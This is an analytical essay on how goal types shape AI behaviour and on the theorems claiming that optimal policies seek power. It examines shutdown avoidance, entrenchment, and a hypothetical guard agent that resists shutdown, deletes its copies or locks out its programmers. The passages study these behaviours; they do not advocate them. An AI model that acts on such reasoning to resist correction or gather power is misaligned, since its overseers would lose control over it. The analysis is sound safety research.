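Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Intelligent Agents*, describe a robot on a grid that needs five moves to reach its target. If each move works as intended 80% of the time and the robot tries the five moves in order, it arrives with a probability of about 0.33. Suppose another plan would get it there half the time. A reward of 1 for success gives the two plans expected scores of 0.33 and 0.5, while a penalty of 1 for failure gives them −0.67 and −0.5. The second plan scores higher in both cases, so the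 robot chooses it.

This relies on each history getting a single score. If the robot instead collects a reward at every step and can affect the number of steps, adding a constant to every reward can change what it does. In Wooldridge and colleagues' example, each move has a reward of −0.04 and reaching the target has a reward of 1, so if moves always work, the robot takes a shortest route. Adding 0.08 to every reward changes the robot's goal, because each move now earns 0.04 and the robot does best by wandering for as long as it can before finishing.

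An AI system with the goal of avoiding failure has an ordinary achievement goal if "failure" just means not reaching some target. This is worth checking when a developer claims that a system is safe because its goal is to avoid failure.

### What still differs

The two kinds of goal differ in more than wording. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance and Achievement Goal Types*, by Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues, proposes separate reward functions for the four types of goal in its title, which would be pointless if the types differed only in phrasing.

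Achievement goals often have small targets, while avoidance goals often allow the agent to be almost anywhere. Rob is in Sam's office with coffee in 8 of the 64 states, so 8 states satisfy the goal of reaching that situation and 56 satisfy the goal of avoiding it. But some achievement goals have large targets. Sam doesn't want coffee in 32 of the 64 states, so the goal of satisfying him is one of these. Some avoidance goals are also strict, such as keeping a room at exactly 20°C, which rules out nearly every temperature. The proportion also depends on how you describe the states. If Sam can want a latte, an espresso or nothing, he doesn't want coffee in only a third of the states instead of half, even though the task is much the same.

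Even a small set of bad states can be hard to avoid, because the agent has to stay out of it the whole time. Having more time makes an achievement goal easier but an avoidance goal harder. Suppose something moved Rob to one of its 64 states at random every minute. The chance that Rob would be in one particular state at least once in 100 minutes is 1 − (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 79%. Rob would therefore probably succeed by luck if that state were its target, and probably fail if it were the only bad state.

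An agent can also finish with an achievement goal. The software agents that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe drop an achievement goal once they believe they have met it or that it has become impossible. They keep an ordinary maintenance goal, suspending it while all is well and reactivating it when something goes wrong. An agent that has reached G has succeeded for good, whereas one that has stayed out of B so far might still fail later. Uncertainty can blur this difference. Bostrom's paperclip-maker, for example, never stops checking whether it has met its goal because it can't be certain that it has.

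An agent can sometimes achieve an avoidance goal by doing nothing. Leuştean's agents can always take a "null" action, which does nothing. If Rob starts in the laboratory without coffee, it needs at least five actions to satisfy Sam: two moves to the coffee shop, picking up the coffee, a move to the office and delivering it. The null action won't help unless somebody else brings Sam a coffee. But an agent with an avoidance goal normally starts outside B, so the null action is enough if nothing else is going to bring B about. In a more hostile environment, the agent probably has to act.

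It also matters whether the agent must prevent the bad state or only not cause it. Wooldridge and colleagues write that an agent succeeds in a maintenance task if it avoids every state in B, the set of bad states, and they explain this as never performing actions that result in such a state. But these aren't equivalent. Under the formal definition, the agent fails if the world enters B for any reason. If lightning burns down a house, a robot with the goal that the house never burns down has failed, even though it didn't start the fire. That robot has to guard against lightning and arsonists as well as its own mistakes, whereas a robot that only has to avoid starting fires can ignore lightning.

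### Side constraints

Philosophers describe this last difference as one between goals and side constraints. A side constraint, a term from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a rule against doing something oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example in which W will kill X, Y and Z unless A kills B, who has provoked nobody. If A's goal is to minimise the number of murders, A should kill B. If A has a side constraint against murder, A must not kill B, even though W will then kill three people.

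In Nozick's view, A's duty not to kill doesn't conflict with a duty to save lives, because there is no duty to save lives. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy* (2019), a set of lecture notes, makes this point about a sheriff who could save innocent people from a mob by killing an innocent person. The sheriff may save them if he can do so without killing anyone innocent, but he isn't required to.

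It can seem paradoxical to think murder so terrible and yet refuse to commit one to prevent three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to two assumptions, that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that these results can be added up across victims. Nozick rejects this reasoning because each person has a separate life, and killing one person to save others would use that person for their benefit. Essential Scholars (2022), an introduction to Nozick's ideas, explains that Nozick's side constraints protect people's capacity to form plans for their lives and act on them. The Encyclopedia describes his case as suggestive but not compelling. Developers might have a more practical reason to give an AI system side constraints if they don't trust its predictions about which harmful actions would prevent worse ones.

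In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' classification, a side constraint is closer to a goal about actions than a goal about states. If F is the set of forbidden actions and aₜ is what the agent does at time t, the constraint is that aₜ is never in F. This differs from the goal of taking as few forbidden actions as possible, which might lead a machine to harm one person today to stop itself harming five next year. Under a side constraint, the machine must not harm the one person, whatever it expects to do later.

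### Four examples

The coffee robot is the simplest example. It has an achievement goal that it can finish but usually can't meet by doing nothing, and it has no bad state to prevent. Telling it never to let coffee spill on the carpet adds an avoidance goal. Leuştean notes that people can specify more complex tasks by combining the two kinds of goal.

A thermostat is harder to classify. Wooldridge and colleagues describe its goal as maintaining the temperature of a room, but it turns on the heating only once the room is too cold, so it fails at the goal of never letting the room get too cold. It has a reactive maintenance goal, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues write as □(¬φ → ◇φ), meaning that whenever φ is false, it later becomes true again. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) contrasts this with proactive maintenance, in which the agent avoids situations that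 will violate the goal. Reactive maintenance is adequate for room temperature, but not for preventing a bad state that can't be undone.

In other respects, the thermostat's goal is demanding. Only a narrow range of temperatures satisfies it, the job never ends, and doing nothing works only in warm weather. The thermostat also responds to cold from any source, such as a snowstorm or an open window. But it can only turn the heating on or off, so it can't shut the window or stop people from opening it. An agent's behaviour depends on its abilities as well as its goal.

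A bodyguard's goal that the client never gets killed is a proactive avoidance goal. Many states of the world satisfy it, and it lasts until the contract ends. On most days, the client would have been safe without a bodyguard, but the bodyguard doesn't know in advance which days those are. Everyone is obliged not to attack the client, but the bodyguard must also protect them. Nozick holds that a right not to be attacked doesn't include a right to protection, which people most commonly acquire by contract, such as the one the bodyguard signed. A decent bodyguard also has side constraints and won't use a bystander as a human shield. The goal of protecting the client wouldn't rule that out by itself.

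If a machine's only instruction is to harm no one, and that instruction is a side constraint, the machine can usually satisfy it by doing nothing, even while somebody drowns in front of it. To make the machine useful, its developers would have to give it a goal as well, and the constraint would then limit how it pursued that goal.

If the machine is instead given the avoidance goal that nobody ever comes to harm, its task is much more demanding. People are getting hurt all the time, so it will almost certainly fail whatever it does. If all failures count equally, it has little reason to prefer one action to another. So its developers would probably tell it to minimise harm. That would give it a reason to intervene in every fight and kitchen accident within reach, and perhaps to seek the power to reach more of them.

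The side constraint is also harder to state than it looks. Doing nothing can cause harm, for example when the machine is driving a car at 70 miles an hour. Nearly every useful action carries a small risk of hurting someone, so the developers would have to decide how much risk to allow, and whether the constraint has exceptions. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". A machine whose constraint had that exception would be allowed to harm people whenever it predicted that nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.

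## What the theorems about optimal policies prove

Anyone who argues from a chess robot or a paperclip-maker can be accused of picking the example to suit the conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this objection by proving a result about most goals at once. Their result is narrower than the title suggests, because "optimal", "power" and "tend" all have technical meanings in the paper.

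### Markov decision processes

The theorems use a standard model of choice, the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions that the agent can take;
- transitions, which give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another;
- a reward for each state, which is a number.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

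Agents in this model usually care less about later rewards. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, by multiplying a reward that is k steps away by γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. A policy that takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore has the value

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

or the average of this if chance is involved. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value from every state.

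Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment of only eight states. The agent starts in a hallway, where it can shut down permanently, go through a doorway on the left into one room, or go through a doorway on the right into another. Each room has two spots, one at the top and one at the bottom, and the agent can't leave a room once it has entered. In the right-hand room, it can stay at either spot or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that an agent at the top has to move to the bottom on the next step.

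This description leaves out the rewards. The method is to hold the environment fixed, vary the rewards, and see which choices are most often optimal.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the value of an optimal policy that starts in state s. This measures how well the agent can do from s under one particular reward function, so its average over many reward functions measures how well the agent can do in general. They make two corrections to the average. They subtract the reward for s itself, since the agent is already there and can't change that, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

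POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same random reward for ever, so its power is 1/2. An agent at the bottom of the right-hand room can choose the better of two spots, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3. At the bottom of the left-hand room, the agent's power is

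(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. This is in between because, if the top spot is the better one, the agent can be there only every other step.

This notion of power is close to what Levinstein and Rushing call goal agnostic power, and it has nothing to do with control over other people. It assumes the agent can find the best policy, which can give odd results. For example, there is some policy under which you pick the winning lottery numbers, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows how to find. An agent can then have less power in a place with excellent opportunities it will never discover than in a place with two ordinary opportunities it will discover.

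### What "most" means

How much power a state has depends on the reward functions you average over. If you are certain that the agent gets a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the maximum possible power, and the spots in the two rooms have none. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds whatever you believe about the agent's rewards.

Their solution was to count permutations. Take any reward function and list every way of giving the same numbers to different states. For each item on the list, check whether it gives state A more power than state B, or less. They write that A has more power "for most" reward functions if, whichever reward function you started with, at least as many items favour A as favour B. They compare this to a vote, in which ties are abstentions. (The full theorem lets each item be a probability distribution over reward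 functions, but the counting works in the same way.)

"Most" therefore means only "at least half" here. The count also weights every permutation equally, though Turner and colleagues say in a note that we might expect some to be more likely in practice.

The proof works by pairing reward functions. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at both spots in the left-hand room and 0 everywhere else. It then gets 1 at every step if it starts at the bottom of the left-hand room, but nothing if it starts at the bottom of the right-hand room. Swapping the rooms' rewards, top for top and bottom for bottom, makes the right-hand room better.

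The swap turns any reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right. The agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand one, so after the swap the right is worth at least as much as the left was before, and the left is worth no more than the right was before. No two reward functions become the same one after the swap, so those that favour the left can never outnumber those that favour the right. Pairing them in the other direction fails because the agent can stay at the top on the right and has no equivalent option on the left.

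The general theorem is that states with more options have more power for most reward functions. An option here is the discounted time a policy leads the agent to spend in each state. Options that are not uniquely best under any reward function don't count. State A has at least as much power as state B for most reward functions if some way of swapping pairs of states turns every remaining option from B into an option from A.

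### Keeping options open

A second theorem compares two actions. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow the other, and the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action, then the first action tends to be optimal, meaning that it is optimal for most reward functions in the sense above. In the example, going right tends to be optimal compared with going left, and it tends to lead to more power. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, since it can still break an intact vase later.

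Shutdown needs a separate argument because the rooms don't contain an exact copy of it. To reach a spot in either room, the agent has to pass through a doorway, where it may get a poor reward, whereas shutting down involves no such step. Turner and colleagues therefore consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so that only where it ends up matters. They prove that, for any given state, most reward functions don't lead such an agent to end up staying there, provided that it has other states to stay in.

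An agent can pass through an ordinary state without ending up there, as when a robot walks across the exact centre of a room. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, if a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, most reward functions make it best to go right, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of endings.

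In restating these results, Thorstad ranks shutdown below both rooms at every discount rate. This is stronger than what Turner and colleagues prove, and it isn't true in general. If the agent discounts the future and seven of the eight states give a reward of 1, the ranking depends on which state gives 0. Going left is better than shutting down if the 0 is on the shutdown state. Shutting down is better if the 0 is on the left-hand doorway, which the agent has to go through, or on the bottom spot, which it has to keep coming back to. So shutdown is better than the left-hand room in two of the eight cases and worse in one. The example is contrived, but it shows how much the ranking of shutdown below the rooms depends on the assumption about average reward.

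Agents also don't always head for the state that gives them the most power. Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, corrected one of his early interpretations after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, found a problem with it. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he gives the example of a student with three possible careers. College leads to two of them. Trade school leads to the third, and also lets her go on to college afterwards. Trade school therefore gives her more power, because all three careers are still open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one for her, then two times out of three she should go straight to college. The best action depends on where the agent starts, and Turner concluded that the example ruled out any theorem that agents simply seek out the states with the most power or resources.

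"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but doesn't prove, that optimal policies for very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. The paper states that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power in its sense takes power away from others, and that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### Satisficers and other retargetable procedures

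*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't come only from maximising. This matters for real AI systems, which rarely act optimally. It also means that developers can't count on removing the tendency by building systems that settle for less.

They argue that what matters is whether a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its goal setting can turn it towards different outcomes. Suppose that a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, the player survives and gets an apple, or the player survives and gets a cherry. Let these endings be worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser picks the ending worth 10. A satisficer picks at random from the endings worth at least some threshold, in this example 3.

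| Death | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser picks | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry | 1 |

The maximiser survives under four of the six permutations. The satisficer favours survival under two and is indifferent under the other four. Averaged over all six, both survive two times out of three. The same is true of an agent that picks the worst ending and of one that picks an ending at random. Two of the three endings involve surviving, and each agent reaches each ending a third of the time on average, because it chooses either by value alone or at random.

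The general theorem applies when each goal setting that makes a procedure favour A has n permutations that make it favour B instead, with no overlaps. At least n times as many settings then make the procedure favour B as make it favour A. For example, if staying alive leads to 500 times as many outcomes as dying, at least 500 times as many settings make a maximiser or satisficer favour staying alive as make it favour dying.

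The satisficers in this theorem pick a final outcome at random, with every good-enough outcome equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, whereas acting at random would be like turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer that considered doing nothing first, and stopped there if that was acceptable, would be biased towards doing nothing, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. People who hope satisficing will make a system safe should probably ask for a bias like this as well as a lower threshold.

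The theorem also gives different predictions depending on what the procedure is retargetable over. Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down straight away. If you can retarget the procedure over first actions, it tends to choose one of the four that kill the player. If you can retarget it over later outcomes, it tends to choose climbing down, because a living player can reach far more of those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli think the second sort of procedure is more useful and more worrying.

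Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. The DQN algorithm doesn't explore well enough to get out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for collecting items can't make it produce a player that leaves. A better algorithm, such as Go-Explore, finds the other rooms, so changing the rewards can send its player there. They speculate that more impressive training methods will usually be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power. On this view, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, not because their goals gave them no reason to seek power.

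The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that can't be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli's toy example is a player that walks into the ghost regardless of its goal setting. A more realistic case is a system that only imitates what people do, since it has no utility function to permute.

### Goals compatible with training

Another gap between these theorems and real systems is that a developer may know exactly which rewards a system received in training and still not know what goal, if any, it learned from them. Training is also supposed to shape the goal, so the result is unlikely to be a random choice from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by counting only the goals that training leaves open.

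The training-compatible goals are the reward functions under which everything the agent does in training is optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent in levels where a coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour was compatible with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of getting to the end. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

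Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it saw in training. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can keep returning to some other states. So if a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice for a reasonably patient agent, that goal must give shutdown a higher reward than any of those states.

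Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states produces a new goal. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so it avoids shutdown. Neither state came up in training, so the new goal fits the agent's training as well as the old one. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown produces n goals that favour avoiding it, and no two goals that favour shutdown produce the same new goal. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if n is nine.

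This is an improvement because it gives a reason why a permuted goal might turn up in practice. Training rewards give the agent no direct information about situations that never arose. But the proof relies on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal and be patient, there must be finitely many states and actions, and no reward can be negative. The last assumption matters for avoidance goals, since people often express those as penalties.

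The two assumptions that seem hardest to accept are that the new situation has no connection to anything in training and that the agent's goal is a random draw from the compatible ones. An AI system that sees an engineer reach for the off switch has usually learned a lot about engineers and switches in training. Training may also favour some compatible goals over others, for example because they are simpler. If the favoured goals mostly lead the agent to accept shutdown, it doesn't matter that they are a small minority of the compatible goals.

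### When states record the past

All these counts depend on how you divide the world into states. Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B. If it presses A first, it disables itself for good. If it presses B first, it stays active and can bring about many different things. There is one state after A and many after B, so pressing B tends to be optimal.

Now suppose a logbook records which button the agent selects at each step, even when the button does nothing, and each different record counts as a different state. After three presses there are eight possible records, four beginning with A and four with B, and the split stays equal however many more presses follow. If each record can have its own reward, neither first move has an advantage, and the agent has as much power when disabled as when active.

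In an online discussion, a critic objected to Turner that you can add a log to any environment without changing anything else about it, so it would be strange if doing so removed the agent's reason to stay active. The critic added that the log doesn't have to be an actual logbook, because in a complicated world a security camera that films the agent has the same effect.

Turner agreed that the result disappears if rewards can depend on the whole record in any way. The same freedom made the device with the moving arm a perfect expected-utility maximiser. But he replied that the goals people would want to give an AI system have a lot of structure, and mostly depend on the state of the world rather than on which buttons the agent has pressed. With goals like that, he expects agents to keep avoiding shutdown in practice.

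That reply is sensible, but it gives up some of the theorems' appeal. The critic had suggested weighting each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has it, with simpler goals getting more weight. Turner's definition of power allows this, since you can average over any reward functions you choose. But the theorems count permutations equally, so the claim that realistic goals favour staying active needs a separate argument.

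### Shutdown, Dreamland and luck

Thorstad argues that even if we accept the theorems, they don't support the conclusion that people worry about. He makes three objections.

Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. In the argument from power-seeking, the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown is a reply to the objection that we could just switch off a system that was trying to take over. It doesn't show that any system would try to take over. Staying active is compatible with wanting to help people or save the whales. An agent that wants to keep its options open may also have a reason to leave people alone, because a world without them would have fewer agents to interact with.

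Thorstad grants that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering everyone as necessary to prevent shutdown. Defenders can reply that something close to this might be true for a system that people are determined to switch off. But the two-room example doesn't represent people or what it would take to stop them. The theorems show that such a system would have a reason to stay on, but they don't show what it would do to avoid being switched off.

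His next objection uses an example he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Each state consists of something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem about keeping options open, entering Dreamland then tends to be optimal. Three states would be enough to match the right-hand room, provided the agent could also stay where it was, and with thousands of states Dreamland would offer far more options.

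If defenders accept this result, then giving AI systems a Dreamland to go to is an easy way to make them safe. If they reject it, presumably they think a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would care no more about Dreamland than about a single shutdown state. Thorstad sympathises with this answer. But it means we can't predict what agents will want by counting states, and the original argument that they would avoid shutdown relied on that count.

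Dreamland and the logbook show the same weakness. You can make an option look attractive by dividing it into more states, or make the options come out equal by recording more about each, without changing anything a realistic goal would be about. A defender could count only the differences that realistic goals are likely to be about. That count might well still favour survival, since an active system can affect far more of the things people build systems to affect. But the defender would then have to say what those goals are, and the theorems were meant to make that unnecessary.

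Thorstad's last objection is about what we can learn about any particular agent from a count over permuted goals. Suppose an agent in the two-room example gets 3 for being shut down, 2 at either spot in the left-hand room, 1 at either spot in the right-hand room and 0 everywhere else. This agent will shut itself down. If you swap the 3 with one of the 1s, a patient agent goes right, and if you instead swap the 3 with the 2 for the bottom left spot, the agent goes left.

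There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. An agent that maximises average reward strictly prefers shutdown under 321 of them and strictly prefers one of the rooms under 1,210, with ties under the rest. The theorem therefore holds by a wide margin in this case, but the agent with the original rewards still shuts itself down, because its decision depends only on the rewards it has.

The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements, which Thorstad doubts. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents and a different upbringing, he might conceivably have had these values reversed, but he doesn't think he avoided this by luck alone. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways. A crime ranks first in 18 of them, but this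 doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we aren't completely ignorant about an AI system's goals. But they add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but their theorems don't address how hard it is to design one.

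The result about training-compatible goals is a better reply, because training failed to rule out the permuted goals in that result. Whether it succeeds depends on how training carries over to new situations. Thorstad's upbringing, for example, settled his attitude to many crimes that he has never had the chance to commit. But Krakovna and Kramar assume, in effect, that nothing an agent learns in training carries over in this way to states it hasn't seen. If real systems generalise more like people, they were never likely to have most of the goals in the count.

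## When an agent that only avoids catastrophe has reason to seek power

Turner and colleagues' theorems count all kinds of goals together, so they don't show whether an agent that only has to avoid a bad state has as much reason to seek power as one that has to reach a good state. Three invented examples suggest an answer, though they are greatly simplified and are not published results.

### Ten end states

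In the first invented example, an agent can shut down or reach any of nine other end states. Only the end state matters, and only the agent's actions change anything.

Suppose the agent has to reach one particular state out of the ten. Nine of the ten possible goals rule out shutdown. If the agent instead has to avoid one particular state, only the goal of avoiding shutdown rules it out. Under the other nine goals, an agent that shuts down has succeeded, and no other end state would be better.

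The theorems' ordering holds in both cases, since "most" only means that at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutting down. Of the ten goals of reaching a state, nine favour staying on and one favours shutting down. Of the ten goals of avoiding a state, one favours staying on and the other nine favour neither, so the ordering is of very little use in predicting what an agent with such a goal will do.

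The difference comes from how many states the goal forbids. Of all the possible goals that forbid exactly k of the ten states, a fraction k/10 forbid shutdown. Forbidding nine states is the same as requiring the agent to reach the tenth. But even among avoidance goals that forbid only six states, most forbid shutdown.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown won't necessarily shut down. If it picks at random from the nine acceptable states, it shuts down only one time in nine. But it has no reason to resist an engineer who wants to switch it off. It would prefer shutdown if continuing to run had even a slight disadvantage, and would prefer to keep running if that had even a slight advantage. Continuing has no advantage in this example only because nothing except the agent can bring about the bad state.

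### A guard with a hundred-year job

In the second invented example, a guard has to prevent a catastrophe that outside causes have a 1% chance of bringing about each year if the guard does nothing. A guard that does nothing will probably avoid the catastrophe this year, but its chance of avoiding it for 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Resources that cut the yearly risk to 0.1% raise that chance to about 90%, and resources that cut the risk to 0.01% raise it to about 99%.

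| Yearly risk | Success over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent whose only goal is to avoid a catastrophe can have a strong reason to seek power. A maximiser that must avoid one for 100 years always has a reason to gather more resources if doing so has no downside. The first tenfold cut in risk adds about 54 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 8.5, the third adds 0.9, and later cuts keep adding something. A satisficer that accepts any chance of at least 90% stops after the first cut. One that accepts a chance of one in three has no reason to start, because its chance is already higher than that.

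The maximiser does stop if gathering resources is itself dangerous. Suppose people fight back, so that each tenfold cut in risk has a 1% chance of setting off the catastrophe. The first two cuts are still worth making. The third would lower the guard's overall chance of success from 97.0% to 96.9%, so the guard stops after two.

Whether the satisficer has reason to seek power depends on how long its job lasts. For a ten-year job, it can do nothing and still have a 90% chance of success. For a 1,000-year job, it needs to cut the risk to 0.01% a year to have the same chance. If the job has no end date, any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes eventual failure almost certain. The satisficer can still succeed if it keeps reducing the risk. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the satisficer has about a 98% chance of never failing. But to keep reducing the risk, it may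 have to keep gathering resources, even though it is only a satisficer.

By contrast, an agent that wants a good event to happen, with the same 1% chance each year, has a 63% chance of success within a century if it does nothing. So in a dangerous world, an avoidance goal can give an agent more reason to seek power than an achievement goal does.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), discusses a related objection to the argument from power-seeking, that extreme amounts of power don't generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts. The paper calls this doubtful, at least for many open-ended goals. The guard example suggests that whether extreme power helps depends on the goal. If the job lasts 100 years, moderate resources give the guard a 99% chance of success and more would add little, but if the job has no end date, the guard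 can always use more.

Whether an agent that only tries to prevent a catastrophe needs control over things people need depends on the catastrophe. To prevent an asteroid impact, it would need telescopes and rockets, and might get them by asking. A nuclear war would be caused by people, so the most reliable way to reduce the risk may be to control what they do. An AI system trying to prevent a catastrophe therefore seems most likely to come into conflict with people when they could cause that catastrophe.

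### Switching off the guard

The guard also has a reason to resist shutdown, because the yearly risk goes back to 1% once it is gone. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a general result about an agent that can prevent somebody from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent reliably prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if the two prospects are exactly balanced or it can't compare them.

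Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request similarly changes an AI system's situation. It is evidence that staying on could lead to a catastrophe, because people presumably have reasons for asking. If the system cares about what people want, it also has to weigh obeying an order against disobeying it. He adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals, so showing that self-preservation is usually useful doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown when staying on would lead to catastrophe.

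This reply should appeal to an agent that wants to avoid catastrophe, but it is weaker when the agent is important to preventing one. Suppose the hypothetical guard has cut the yearly risk to 0.1% when people ask it to shut down because they think it is about to cause a catastrophe. Let q be the probability the guard gives to their being right. Its chance of success is (1 − q) × 0.905 if it stays on and 0.366 if it shuts down, so even a guard that takes the warning seriously does better by staying on unless q is above about 60%.

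If an equally good guard could take over immediately, any value of q above zero would make shutdown the better choice. Developers who want an AI system to accept shutdown while it is protecting something important could therefore make sure that it has such a replacement and knows it does.

### When the agent only has to behave itself

In the last invented example, the catastrophe is still 1% likely each year, but the agent only has a side constraint against causing it. It can satisfy the constraint by doing nothing, which takes no resources, and it can't violate the constraint once somebody switches it off. If this is its only instruction, it has no reason to seek power.

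Even if avoiding catastrophe gives an agent no reason to seek power, any other goal it has may do so. For example, a coffee robot forbidden to hurt anyone could have a reason to buy up all the coffee beans in town.

The constraint also has different effects from a goal of minimising the agent's own violations. Suppose a hacker or a fault has a 0.1% chance each year of making the agent cause the catastrophe, which adds up to nearly 10% over 100 years. An agent that wants to minimise its future violations has a reason to reduce that risk now. It might disable itself, which works if nobody can restart it. If somebody could, it might first delete its copies, lock out its programmers or set up defences against interference. An agent with a strict side constraint has no such reason, because nobody is asking it to do anything forbidden yet.

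Developers could easily build the minimising version by accident. A reward function that subtracts a point for each violation and sums the points over time rewards an agent for having fewer violations in total. Nothing in that function makes the agent ignore how its present actions affect its future conduct.

### Goals an agent can't be sure it has met

An agent with an achievement goal can end up in much the same position as the guard, even after it has succeeded. Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced system to protect its survival, or a successor's, at least until it has fully achieved its goal, but some agents may never be sure that they have achieved theirs.

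Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call the resulting behaviour "entrenchment" and derive it from three assumptions:

- the agent is an expected-utility maximiser;
- it never gives a probability of exactly zero to anything that could have turned out to be the case;
- it gets utility only from reaching at least its goal, and from nothing else.

Goldstein and Robinson's example is a larger version of Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips makes a million and keeps making more, even though it is 99.999% confident that it has succeeded. They expect the agent to use up resources until it is competing with people for them.

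It may seem odd that such a tiny doubt could matter so much. Let p be the probability that the agent has already succeeded, and r the probability that some further action would put things right if it hasn't. Assuming the action can't undo a success, the agent's overall chance is

p + (1 − p)r.

The agent can no longer change p, so it chooses the action with the highest r, however close p is to 1. An agent that is 99.999% sure it has succeeded therefore makes the same choices as one that knows it has failed. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing resources to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. By this reasoning, the machine might carry on after finding a proof, in case the proof contained a mistake.

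The agent eventually stops recounting if it cares even slightly about the effort. Suppose it starts with a 0.1% doubt, each recount halves that doubt, and the agent would give up a millionth of the value of success to avoid the effort of a recount. The ninth recount is worth about two millionths and the tenth slightly less than one millionth, so the agent stops after nine. Entrenchment therefore requires an agent that cares about nothing besides its goal, not even effort. This is a good reason not to build an agent with a single goal and unlimited patience, but it is weaker evidence about agents with several goals.

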